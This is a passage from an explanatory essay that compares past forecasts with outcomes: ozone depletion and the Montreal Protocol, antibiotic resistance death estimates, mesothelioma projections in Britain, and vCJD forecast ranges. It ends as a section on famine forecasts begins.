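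Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still debating the cause of the hole. Two months before Farman's paper appeared, countries had already agreed in Vienna to meet again in 1987, so the hole did not start the negotiations, but images of it made them more urgent. The original treaty only limited CFC production, and later amendments phased out production entirely.

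To estimate what the treaty achieved, researchers simulate a "world avoided", in which nobody controls these gases. In the version Douglass and colleagues describe, emissions grow by 3 percent a year, well below the 9 percent of the early 1970s. By 2014, October ozone over Antarctica is routinely below 100 Dobson units, compared with around 150 in the simulation with the treaty. By 2060 it is below 50, with large losses worldwide, whereas with the treaty it is above 300 and the hole is closing.

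The US Environmental Protection Agency used modelling to estimate that full compliance would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States and about 1.6 million deaths from it, as Willi and colleagues report.

These simulations exaggerate what the treaty itself achieved, because they assume that production would have kept growing until 2060 even as the ozone layer disappeared. A later treaty or national bans would have been far more likely. But there is good evidence that cutting CFCs prevented serious harm. Scientists had measured chlorine destroying ozone, and the concentration of chlorine in the stratosphere stopped rising and then fell as expected after production ended. By the standard set out earlier for self-defeating forecasts, the warning deserves credit for harm that did not happen.

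### Lead times and recovery

Counted from Molina and Rowland's paper in 1974, the lead times are:

| Event | Year | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ban on CFCs in most spray cans | 1978 | 4 years |
| Ozone hole begins to form | about 1980 | about 6 years |
| Farman's team reports the hole | 1985 | 11 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 13 years |
| Ozone-depleting gases over Antarctica peak | about 2000 | about 26 years |
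| Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level (forecast) | about 2066 | about 92 years |

The treaty came thirteen years after the warning, which is fast for a global agreement, but the hole opened after only six, too soon to be prevented. Air takes five to seven years to travel from the tropics through the stratosphere to the layer where the hole forms, so much of the chlorine that opened it was already on its way when the warning appeared.

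Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the whole world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975 with substitutes and methods they judge to have been feasible at the time. For example, manufacturers would have switched nearly all spray cans to other propellants, and better servicing would have reduced leaks from refrigerators. The peak in ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have been about 20 percent lower at middle latitudes and 30 percent lower near the poles. The global ozone layer would have recovered about 20 years sooner, and the Antarctic hole 25 years sooner.

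A smaller, shallower hole would still have formed. Even with the substitutions, the peak level over Antarctica would have roughly matched the actual level in 1985. The calculation left other ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the halons in fire extinguishers, at their actual levels, so a broader ban would have achieved somewhat more. It also assumed immediate worldwide agreement on a theory that many scientists did not yet accept.

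The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next one, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year. (NOAA is the US agency for weather and oceans.)

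The treaty does not ban the use of ozone-depleting gases as raw materials, and leaks from factories that use them this way could delay recovery beyond these dates. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) puts these leaks at typically 3.6 percent of production, instead of the 0.5 percent used as a reference case. If leaks continue at that rate, recovery at middle latitudes could be delayed by about seven years.

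The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the forecast is on track. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and reports that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases were still at their 2000 level.

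## Antibiotic resistance: an early warning without numbers and later numbers in dispute

Scientists could check the ozone forecasts because instruments measure the ozone layer directly. Nobody can measure deaths from antibiotic resistance that way, and estimates for the same year differ by a factor of four depending on which deaths researchers count.

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from multiplying. Bacteria are resistant if they survive a dose that would kill others of their kind. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, the first antibiotic in wide use, in 1928. In 1945, soon after it reached ordinary patients, he warned that bacteria could become resistant to it.

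### How bacteria become resistant

Penicillin blocks the enzymes that bacteria use to build their cell walls, so growing cells burst. Some bacteria make an enzyme, penicillinase, that breaks down the drug. Others build their walls with altered enzymes that penicillin can't bind to. Bacteria can also resist some antibiotics by pumping them out of the cell.

Antibiotics make resistant bacteria more common by killing their competitors, even when the dose is adequate. Suppose a patient carries a million bacteria, of which ten are resistant, and a course of treatment kills 99.9 percent of the susceptible ones. About 1,000 susceptible bacteria survive along with the ten resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 0.001 to 1 percent. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the patient takes a second course, the resistant share reaches 91 percent.

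Bacteria can also pass resistance to each other. Many resistance genes are on plasmids, small rings of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another, sometimes of a different species. A single plasmid may carry genes for resistance to several drugs, so treatment with one drug can favour bacteria that resist them all.

### What Fleming warned about

Fleming warned of the danger in a *New York Times* interview in June 1945. That August he said in a BBC talk, preserved as Wellcome Collection's *Discovery of penicillin*, that wrong dosage could lead to "educated microbes".

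Fleming gave the fullest version of his warning in his Nobel lecture that December, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945). Because penicillin is hardly poisonous, he said, doctors need not fear giving too much, but there might be a danger in giving too little. Researchers could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too weak to kill them, and the same had occasionally happened in patients. He feared it would happen more often once anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. To illustrate his moral, "If you use penicillin, use enough", he described a Mr X who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin and makes his streptococci resistant. Mr X then infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works.

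Because the lecture has no numbers or dates, we can grade only its mechanism and its lead time.

### Resistance in hospitals

Resistance to penicillin spread almost at once. American doctors had already reported resistant staphylococci, a common cause of wound infections, in 1942. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14 percent of the staphylococci from patients were resistant in 1946, 38 percent in 1947 and 59 percent in 1948. By the late 1960s the share was above 80 percent in many places, both inside and outside hospitals. Bacteria became resistant to other drugs too. Some tuberculosis patients had resistant bacteria within a year of streptomycin's approval, according to *Antimicrobial Resistance and Its Drivers*.

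Later accounts give Fleming full credit for predicting resistance. ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics* says that his predictions soon came true, and the consultancy KPMG wrote in 2014 that his warnings were "being fully realised". He was right that exposure to penicillin favours resistant bacteria, that these bacteria spread to other people, and that someone who never misused the drug can die as a result.

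But underdosing by careless buyers was not the main cause. The staphylococci in Barber's hospital mostly made penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and spread from patient to patient. Ernst Chain, who shared Fleming's Nobel Prize, and Edward Abraham had described such an enzyme in 1940. Britain restricted penicillin to prescription in 1947, yet resistance kept rising in hospitals, where doctors chose the dose. Fleming's example has also not come true, since the streptococcus that causes most bacterial sore throats is still susceptible to penicillin.

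Fleming's lecture did not mention overuse at normal doses, which turned out to matter more. A former student, Bill Frankland, told Imperial College London that he had heard Fleming warn about overuse by doctors in a 1936 lecture. That would make the warning more accurate, but Frankland was recalling it many decades later, when the outcome was well known.

The error affects what people should do. "Use enough" is good advice against bacteria that become resistant in small steps, but people who take it as a reason for longer treatment increase the total exposure that favours resistance.

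In 1959 Japanese researchers studying dysentery unexpectedly found that bacteria could pass each other resistance to several drugs at once. This gave scientists reason to worry about antibiotic use anywhere, including in animals, because harmless bacteria could pass resistance genes to dangerous ones.

### Farm antibiotics and the Swann report

From the early 1950s, farmers added small amounts of antibiotics to feed because it made animals grow faster. This was the kind of underdosing Fleming had feared, but on a far larger scale than one patient treating himself.

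In 1969 a British government committee under the biologist Michael Swann concluded that giving farm animals antibiotics in their feed endangered human health. It recommended that farmers use an antibiotic in feed without a prescription only if the drug had little use in treating people or animals and would not cause resistance to drugs that were useful for treatment.

| Action on antibiotics as growth promoters | Year | Lead time from the Swann report |
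| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain restricts penicillin and tetracyclines in feed | 1971 | 2 years |
| Sweden bans all antibiotic growth promoters | 1986 | 17 years |
| European Union bans the last of them | 2006 | 37 years |
| United States ends the use of medically important antibiotics for growth | 2017 | 48 years |

The American regulator proposed restrictions in 1977, but they took effect forty years later. Britain acted quickly, but vets could still prescribe the restricted drugs, and the rule left out drugs that doctors did not prescribe. European farmers could use avoparcin because it was one of these drugs. It is chemically similar to vancomycin, a drug of last resort in hospitals, and bacteria that resisted one also resisted the other. The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997.

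### The forecast of 10 million deaths a year

For almost seventy years after the warning, nobody estimated how much harm resistance could do worldwide. In 2014 the British government asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review the problem, and his team estimated that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050.

Two consultancies, RAND and KPMG, had modelled the future for the review. The famous figure comes from KPMG's *The global economic impact of anti-microbial resistance* (2014), which estimated deaths in each country as

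deaths = infections × share resistant × share of those patients whom the resistance kills.

KPMG covered three types of bacteria, plus HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, because data on these were available. It consulted experts and drew up four scenarios rather than extending a measured trend. In these scenarios, resistance rose by 40 percentage points or reached 100 percent, and infection rates stayed the same or mostly doubled.

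In *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016) infer that the 10 million came from the scenario in which resistance rises by 40 percentage points and infections double. If a country has 1,000 infections, 20 percent of them resistant, and resistance kills a tenth of those patients, 20 people die. In the scenario, the same country has 2,000 infections, 60 percent of them resistant, and 120 people die, six times as many. If resistance starts at 10 percent instead, deaths rise tenfold. The review put deaths in 2014 at about 700,000, so much of the increase to 10 million came from these two assumptions. De Kraker and colleagues found no data to support either.

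They also criticized the starting figures:

- **Infections.** The European data came disproportionately from large specialist hospitals, which treat the sickest patients, but KPMG applied their infection rates to whole countries. For countries outside the European network, it multiplied the European average by the population.
- **Other parts of the body.** The data covered only bloodstream infections. For each one caused by MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus, KPMG added 7.25 infections elsewhere. The ratios came from two small studies, one with only four MRSA bloodstream infections.
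- **Share resistant.** Doctors in poor countries often test only patients whose first treatment has failed. If 10 of 100 infections are resistant and a hospital tests 30 patients, including those 10, the resistant share looks like 33 percent instead of 10.
- **Deaths per infection.** KPMG's rates ranged from 0.2 to 30 percent and came from an earlier report that did not explain how it had derived them. KPMG also kept them constant to 2050, although better care was already reducing deaths from severe infections.

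Most of these choices probably made the estimate too high, but KPMG expected its figures to be too low overall because it had left out many bacteria and the operations that would become too dangerous to perform. O'Neill's team called the numbers "broad brush estimates" and published no margin of error. The 10 million figure was also a forecast of what would happen without a global response, but people usually quoted it without that condition.

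De Kraker and colleagues feared that unreliable numbers would undermine the fight against resistance, but the figure seems to have helped in the short run. The World Health Organization adopted a global action plan in 2015, and the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting on resistance in 2016.

### Attributable and associated deaths

The most thorough estimates come from the GRAM project (Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance). Its first study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), covered one year. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, by Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), extended the estimates to three decades and added a forecast to 2050. It used 520 million records and covered 22 types of bacteria in 204 countries and territories. For each country, they estimated how many people died with sepsis (organ failure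 caused by infection), which infections and bacteria were responsible, how often the bacteria were resistant, and how much resistance raised the risk of death.

Researchers counted deaths in two ways. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have happened if every resistant infection had been susceptible to antibiotics. Deaths associated with resistance are those that would not have happened if the patients with resistant infections had had no infection.

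A hospital study in Asia shows how far apart the two counts can be. Of patients with resistant infections, 37.7 percent died within 28 days, compared with 30.0 percent of those with susceptible ones, according to Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026). Among 1,000 patients with resistant infections there would be 377 deaths. If the infections had been susceptible, 300 would still have died, so only 77 deaths are attributable to resistance. (This simple comparison ignores other differences between the patients and assumes that none of the 377 would have died without an infection.)

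The gap is similar worldwide. The table's last column divides O'Neill's 10 million by GRAM's forecast for 2050. This magnitude ratio is provisional because nobody yet knows the outcome.

| Deaths per year (millions) | 1990 | 2019 | 2021 | 2050, forecast | O'Neill's figure ÷ GRAM's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributable to resistance | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 5.2 |
| Associated with resistance | 4.78 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 8.22 | 1.2 |

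The O'Neill review's figure of 10 million deaths was nearly right if compared with deaths associated with resistance, but too high by a factor of five if compared with deaths attributable to it. Naghavi and colleagues make the first comparison and call the 10 million "somewhat larger". The second is fairer, because KPMG's formula used the share of patients killed by the resistance itself. Even then the match is imperfect, because KPMG included HIV and malaria, which GRAM left out, and covered far fewer bacteria.

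Other writers have mixed up the two counts. *Antimicrobial Resistance and Its Drivers* compares 4.95 million associated deaths in 2019 with the older estimate of 700,000 and concludes that the world is closer to 10 million deaths than people thought. The figure comparable to the older estimate was the 1.27 million attributable deaths in GRAM's first study.

Recent headlines use the lower count, which covers only attributable deaths. The total in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) matches GRAM's forecast of attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050, or about 1.5 million a year. GRAM forecasts 169 million associated deaths over the same period.

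### More resistance, but hardly more deaths

GRAM's estimates for the past are as important as its forecast. Deaths attributable to resistance rose by only 13 percent from 1990 to 2019, while the world's population grew by almost half. Naghavi and colleagues also identified what had raised and lowered the number of deaths associated with resistance.

| Cause of change, 1990 to 2019 | Effect on associated deaths per year |
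| --- | --- |
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Ageing | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| Changes in the types of infection | −181,000 |
| Changes in the bacteria causing them | +227,000 |
| More of those bacteria resistant | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

Resistance got worse, as Fleming had warned. Vaccines, clean water and better hospital care prevented most of the extra deaths it would have caused, by reducing infections of all kinds or making them less deadly. Deaths attributable to resistance fell by 60 percent among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by 90 percent among people over 70.

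The forecast increase to 2050 also comes mainly from a larger and older population. Naghavi and colleagues expect the age-adjusted rate of deaths attributable to resistance to fall from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. Their forecast could be too low because they did not model the emergence of new resistant bacteria.

Newer data show that resistance is still rising. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* cites WHO surveillance in which one in six laboratory-confirmed infections was resistant in 2023. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40 percent of the bacteria-drug combinations that WHO tracks. Xinhua's *Antibiotic resistance rising among children worldwide, study warns* (2026) describes a study of 106,000 samples from children in 82 countries and regions. The study found that resistance rose in every region between 2004 and 2022, most sharply for drugs that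 doctors try to hold in reserve.

Reducing antibiotic use, the driver of resistance Fleming identified, may have only a modest effect on deaths in the short term. In *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, Singer and colleagues (2026) compared antibiotic use and resistance in 114 countries. They estimated that 10 percent less use would be associated with 38,000 fewer attributable deaths a year, about 3 percent of GRAM's total for 2021, though comparisons between countries can't prove cause and effect.

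### Why the number is still in dispute

The attributable count depends heavily on how much more often patients die when their infection is resistant. If R is the risk of death with a resistant infection divided by the risk with a susceptible one, then in simplified form

attributable deaths = associated deaths × (1 − 1/R).

GRAM's totals for 2021 imply an average R of about 1.32. Of the 4.71 million associated deaths, about 430,000 would be attributable to resistance if R were 1.1, and 1.57 million if it were 1.5. This modest change in R raises the estimate almost fourfold, and R is hard to measure because resistant infections tend to strike people who are already very ill.

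Two studies published in 2026 reached different results on whether resistance adds to deaths. In one, which covered severe infections caught in 41 Asian hospitals, resistance accounted for 19.8 percent of deaths after adjustment for age, illness and other factors, compared with the 10.5 percent implied by earlier modelling. The other, *Mortality and Length of Stay Associated With Community-Acquired Escherichia coli*, covered bloodstream infections caught outside hospital in nine poorer countries and found no higher death rate from resistant infections than from non-resistant ones. Two-thirds of its patients were under 18, and it included only those who reached a hospital with a laboratory.

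Both results could be right for the patients studied. The Asian study also found that resistance raised the risk of death most in lower-middle-income countries and little or not at all in rich ones. GRAM had too little data to estimate such differences and assumed that R was the same everywhere and at every age. If true attributable deaths in 2050 were twice GRAM's forecast, O'Neill's 10 million would be 2.6 times the true number rather than 5.2 times.

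Estimates for children also vary widely. Medical Brief's *Drug-resistant infections killed 3m children worldwide* reports a conference study that put children's deaths from drug-resistant infections above 3 million in 2022. GRAM estimated 840,000 deaths associated with resistance among children under five in 2021. The differences in age group and year probably don't explain the whole gap.

Death records can't settle the dispute, because official statistics usually count a cancer patient who dies of a bloodstream infection as a cancer death. Deaths from asbestos are easier to identify because it causes a rare cancer that has few other causes. GRAM's estimates of how often sepsis contributes to death are based on detailed records from only 23 countries. Regular monitoring of resistance began in Europe and the United States only in the late 1990s, so the figures for 1990 come largely from models.

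Many governments are still not collecting the data that would narrow the range. In 2023, 48 percent of countries sent no data to WHO's surveillance system, and about half of the countries that reported lacked the means to produce reliable figures. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) reports that by November 2026 nearly nine in ten countries had a national plan against resistance, but only 42 countries funded, used and monitored theirs. Only 36 percent of countries had a laboratory able to test for all the bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors.

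## Asbestos disease and variant CJD: deaths forecast from past exposure

Mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, makes asbestos deaths easy to identify. It usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Variant CJD (vCJD) is just as distinctive and always fatal. In both diseases, people fall ill years after breathing in the asbestos fibres or eating the infected beef.

When statisticians forecast deaths from asbestos disease and variant CJD (vCJD), most of the exposure had already happened, so they hardly had to guess at future exposure. The main asbestos forecast was wrong by less than half, but the best-known vCJD forecast still ranged from 63 to 136,000 deaths.

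### The warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, fireproof fibres. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a man who said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom.

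In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price of the factory inspectorate reported on 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, scarring of the lungs, and it was most common among those who had worked longest. In 1960 the pathologist Christopher Wagner and colleagues described 33 people with mesothelioma in South Africa, nearly all of whom had worked in or lived near blue asbestos mines.

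| British action | Year | Lead time from 1898 | Lead time from 1930 | Lead time from 1960 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dust controls in asbestos factories | 1931 | 33 years | 1 year | – |
| Ban on blue and brown asbestos | 1985 | 87 years | 55 years | 25 years |
| Ban on white asbestos | 1999 | 101 years | 69 years | 39 years |

The 1931 rules came quickly but covered factories that made asbestos products, not the shipyards and building sites that used them. Britain's heaviest use came afterwards, between 1950 and 1980, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The early warnings were right that the dust destroyed lungs, but missed that it also caused cancer. None of them estimated how many people would die, so they can be scored only on mechanism and lead time.

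### Projecting mesothelioma from birth cohorts

The first prominent British forecast with numbers came in 1995, when Julian Peto and colleagues published *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain* (1995). They had no direct measure of how much asbestos each generation had inhaled, so they used the deaths themselves as the measure. Britain had kept a register of mesothelioma deaths since 1968. In it, death rates rose steeply with age, and the rise had almost the same shape for every group of men born in the same five years. Only the height of the curve differed. The model was therefore

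death rate = effect of age × effect of birth cohort.

Suppose that men born around 1920 died at a rate of 50 per million in their early fifties and 300 per million in their early seventies, six times as high. If men born around 1940 die at a rate of 100 per million in their early fifties, the model predicts 600 per million in their early seventies. Multiplying each rate by the number of men still alive, and adding up the cohorts, gives the deaths expected in any future year. (These rates are invented.)

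Peto's team forecast that male deaths would peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year in about 2020. They also considered whether doctors had become better at recognizing the disease. If this had raised recorded cases by 20 percent every five years and had stopped by the time of the forecast, the peak would be only 1,300 deaths a year, in about 2010. They called this assumption extreme but arguable.

### The projection against the death register

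Male deaths averaged 2,091 a year from 2011 to 2020 and had fallen to 1,771 by 2024. Compared with the 2011–2020 average, the middle of the main forecast (3,000) has a magnitude ratio of 1.4, and the low alternative has a ratio of 0.6. Deaths stayed roughly level throughout the 2010s, with no sharp peak, so the timing error is measured from the middle of that plateau. The predicted peak was about five years too late (+5).

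*The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005) found that the model had fitted the register well up to 1991, but that during the 1990s death rates in the younger cohorts rose more slowly with age than predicted. The likely reason is that older men had worked with asbestos while its use was growing, whereas men born in the 1940s were exposed to more of it early in their careers than later, so their death rate at 50 was a poor guide to their death rate at 70. Peto's team had expected the highest death rates among men born in the mid-1940s, but the highest have been among men born in 1935–39.

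Hodgson's team, which included Peto, replaced the fixed age curve with an estimate of exposure in each past year, but their forecast was too low. In their preferred model, the risk from a given exposure grows with the time since exposure raised to the power 2.6, so it is about six times as high after 40 years as after 20.

| Deaths a year at the peak | Forecast of 2005 | Average for 2011–2020 | Magnitude ratio |
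| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1,857 | 2,091 | 0.89 |
| Women | 276 | 417 | 0.66 |
| Total | 2,133 | 2,508 | 0.85 |

The actual total was slightly above the forecast's upper limit of 2,450. The team had calculated women's deaths as a fixed function of men's, which worked badly because men and women were exposed to asbestos in different places. Shipbuilding exposed mainly men and cut its asbestos use early, while construction continued to expose both sexes after 1970. Still, both forecasts were close enough to plan hospital care or compensation.

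In 1999 Peto and other colleagues applied the original method to western Europe and projected that male deaths would rise from about 5,000 a year to about 9,000 around 2018. (Hodgson and colleagues misprint the second figure as 90,000.) By 2005 death rates in France, Germany and Italy were already below the projection, and Hodgson and colleagues thought the European peak might be earlier and lower. If deaths across the region fell short by the same proportion as in Britain, the peak was about 6,300 a year.

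Asbestos also causes lung cancer and asbestosis, and UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026) puts deaths from all asbestos diseases in Britain at about 5,000 a year. Worldwide, the World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. Mines, chiefly in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil, still produce more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year. Since mesothelioma typically takes at least 30 years to appear, most of the mesothelioma deaths from today's use will come after 2055.

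### How BSE reached people

Prions are abnormally folded proteins that make normal proteins of the same kind misfold too. They contain no genes and multiply slowly, destroying the brain as they accumulate in it. They also survive the sterilizing methods that kill most germs.

BSE, the prion disease of cattle, spread because farmers fed cattle meat and bone meal made partly from other cattle. Vets identified it in Britain in November 1986, and the government banned such feed for cattle in July 1988. Most cattle went to slaughter at two to two and a half years old, but BSE took about five years to produce symptoms, so only one infected animal in five became a confirmed case. *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002) estimated that people in Great Britain ate about 750,000 infected cattle.

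Government advisers at first thought that BSE was unlikely to infect people. Smith's *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* explains that they believed it came from scrapie, a sheep disease, and that people had eaten infected sheep for centuries without apparent harm. As a precaution, the government banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food in 1989. In March 1996 it announced that ten people had a new form of CJD, probably from BSE.

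### Forecasts of vCJD from 1996 to 2003

The first estimates differed enormously. In 1996 Martin Newby and Philip Thomas of City University calculated that there would be about 130 victims of variant CJD, and at most a few hundred. According to their paper *Rational assessment of risk predictions*, John Pattison, the chairman of the government's advisory committee, objected to making estimates and then suggested that the number might reach 500,000. The microbiologist Richard Lacey was right that BSE could infect people, and warned of it years before the government did, but his article *Science has failed to deliver the facts* (1998) included a warning that 18 million could fall ill, about 100,000 times the eventual number.

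In January 1997, the statistician Simon Cousens and colleagues published a forecast for variant CJD based on 14 cases. The journalist David Leff reported Cousens's conclusion that there could be hundreds to thousands more cases, and that even several more years of data might not rule out a large epidemic.

The most famous range for variant CJD came from Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson and colleagues in August 2000. They tried more than five million combinations of assumptions and kept those consistent with the deaths so far, which allowed between 63 and 136,000 cases. According to HUM-MOLGEN's *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000), there could be more than 6,000 cases only if the average incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms, was about as long as a human life. People who quoted the upper figure often left out this condition.

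In 2001 a French-led team made a far more confident forecast of 205 victims, with a 95 percent chance of no more than 403, according to Innovations Report's *BSE's epidemic proportions*. Cousens said the certainty surprised him. In 2003 Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues forecast 40 more deaths, with a range of 9 to 540, on top of the 121 by the end of 2002, in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*.

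The United Kingdom has had 178 cases, the last of whom died in 2016.

| Forecast | UK total | Average incubation period | Ratio to 178 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newby and Thomas, 1996 | 130 | about 7 years | 0.7 |
| Pattison, 1996 | up to 500,000 | not stated | up to 2,800 |
| Ghani's team, 2000 | 63–136,000 | up to a human lifetime or more | 0.35–760 |
| French-led team, 2001 | 205 (at most 403) | about 17 years | 1.2 (at most 2.3) |
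| Ghani and colleagues, 2003 | 161 (130–661) | 12.6 years | 0.9 (0.7–3.7) |

The range published in 2000 included the actual number of deaths but was too wide to plan with. Roy Anderson, who helped produce it, later told Prospect that "in a normal world we wouldn't have published".

### Why the range was so wide

The forecasters worked backwards from deaths to infections. Deaths in a given year are the sum, over all earlier years, of

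people infected that year × share of them whose disease takes exactly that long to kill.

Anyone who knows two of the three quantities (deaths, infections and the delay between them) can calculate the third. For BSE in cattle, Ghani's group had thousands of cases and feeding experiments that showed the incubation period. For people, they knew only the deaths. Nobody knew how much infected beef it took to infect someone, so nobody knew how many people were infected. Many infections with a long incubation period could produce the same number of early deaths as a few infections with a short one.

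The simplified calculation below shows the size of the problem. It assumes that all the victims were infected in 1989 and that incubation periods vary around their average by 28 percent, the spread that scientists later estimated. The number of victims in each row is chosen to match the 84 deaths that had occurred by the end of 2000. The calculation ignores the time from first symptoms to death and the people who would die of something else first.

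| Average incubation period | Deaths by end of 1999 | By end of 2000 | By end of 2002 | Eventual total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 years | 59 | 84 | 131 | 200 |
| 20 years | 35 | 84 | 300 | 3,800 |
| 30 years | 22 | 84 | 670 | 330,000 |
| Actual | 56 | 84 | 121 | 178 so far |

A delay two and a half times as long raises the eventual total more than 1,600-fold, because 84 deaths would then be only the first few of a huge wave. The rows differ in how fast deaths rise, since a large wave has to start steeply. In this simple version, the deaths by 1999 are already evidence against the longer delays. But the real models allowed incubation periods to vary much more widely, so a few unusually quick cases could appear years before a large, slow wave, with no steep rise to warn of it.

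Deaths fell after 2000, and the upper limit on future deaths fell much faster.

| Data up to the end of | Deaths in that year | Upper limit on future deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 28 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | 20 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 17 | 540 |

Ghani and colleagues attribute the narrowing of the forecast range entirely to the fall in deaths and the stable ages of the victims, not to any laboratory discovery. They forecast 40 more deaths, and 57 followed, a magnitude ratio of 0.7.

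Newby and Thomas argue that their early success shows the government should have listened to them. Their total was close but too low, because they put the time from infection to death at about seven years, which was too short. The French-led team put it at 17 years, which probably helped to make its total too high. Newby and Thomas also dismissed an average incubation period of 30 years, partly because patients' average age at onset was 26. This is weak evidence, because the first patients in any epidemic are those with the shortest incubation periods. The French-led team told them that "to be right too early is to be wrong". That is unfair to a forecast that came true, but ten cases in 1996 could not justify ruling out a long delay.

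Newby and Thomas estimate that the 1988 feed ban saved thousands of lives and the offal ban hundreds, whereas the measures after March 1996 cost about £1 billion a year and saved at most about ten lives. If so, the response to the large forecasts does not explain why so few people died. Most of the dangerous exposure had ended before anyone made those forecasts, and the epidemic stayed small mainly because BSE does not easily infect people and the early bans had worked.

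Neither the asbestos forecasters nor the vCJD forecasters knew how likely a given dose was to kill. The asbestos forecasters could manage without that number because older cohorts had already shown how the risk develops over a lifetime, so they could estimate future deaths from the deaths so far. The vCJD forecasters had a fairly good estimate of how many infected cattle people had eaten, but they had no older cohort. They most needed the distribution of the delay between exposure and death, which would have let them estimate susceptibility from the number of deaths. The 1995 asbestos forecast had a smaller error for a related reason. It assumed that risk would develop with age in younger men as it had in older men.

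### Silent carriers and a possible later wave

The delay between exposure and illness is still unknown for most of the population. Everyone inherits two copies of the prion protein gene, each with one of two variants, M or V, at a position called codon 129. About 40 percent of people of European ancestry have two M copies, as did all but one of the confirmed vCJD patients whom doctors tested. The exception had one copy of each variant and died in 2016, more than 25 years after the likely exposure.

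Kuru, another prion disease, shows that such delays are possible. It spread among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea through funeral rites in which they ate their dead, until the authorities stopped the practice in the late 1950s. CIDRAP's *Kuru study implies risk of waves of vCJD cases* describes 11 people who fell ill between 1996 and 2004, at least 35 years after their last exposure.

Surveys of stored tissue also suggest many people carry the infection without symptoms. Between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000 British appendixes contain abnormal prion protein, which would mean roughly 16,000 to 33,000 people in a population of 65 million. However, researchers found similar rates in people whose appendixes were removed before 1980 and in people born after 1996, and both groups should have had little or no exposure to BSE. Some of the positive results may therefore be unrelated to the cattle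 epidemic.

*Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) forecast 390 future cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000, using a model that allowed for many silent carriers and for infection through blood transfusions. Fewer than ten cases have followed. Most of the forecast cases were among people without the MM type and among transfusion patients. Only three people are known to have fallen ill with vCJD from a transfusion, all from blood given before Britain began filtering out white cells in 1999.

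*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the latest forecast, gives a 48 percent chance of no further cases and an average of 2.7 further cases. Its pessimistic scenario, with an average delay of about 45 years in people without the MM type, produces 65 cases, peaking in the early 2030s. That scenario also implies five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, but none had appeared by September 2025.

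These low numbers still depend on the assumed incubation period. When Roberts and colleagues allowed more very long incubation periods, the average forecast rose from 2.7 to 6.6 cases. When they tested their model by fitting it only to cases up to 2006, it predicted about 7 cases for 2007 to 2023, but there were 18. A large second wave is very unlikely, but a small one could go unnoticed at first. The 2016 patient's illness looked more like ordinary CJD, and only an examination of the brain after death can confirm the variant form. Doctors now carry out autopsies in fewer than 10 percent of suspected CJD cases, down from 70 to 80 percent two decades ago.

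## Famine and resource exhaustion: when the forecast missed the response

The mass-famine forecasts of the late 1960s overstated deaths at least fiftyfold, even though the forecasters were roughly right about population growth. They also gave no range, whereas the widest forecast range for variant CJD deaths included the true number.

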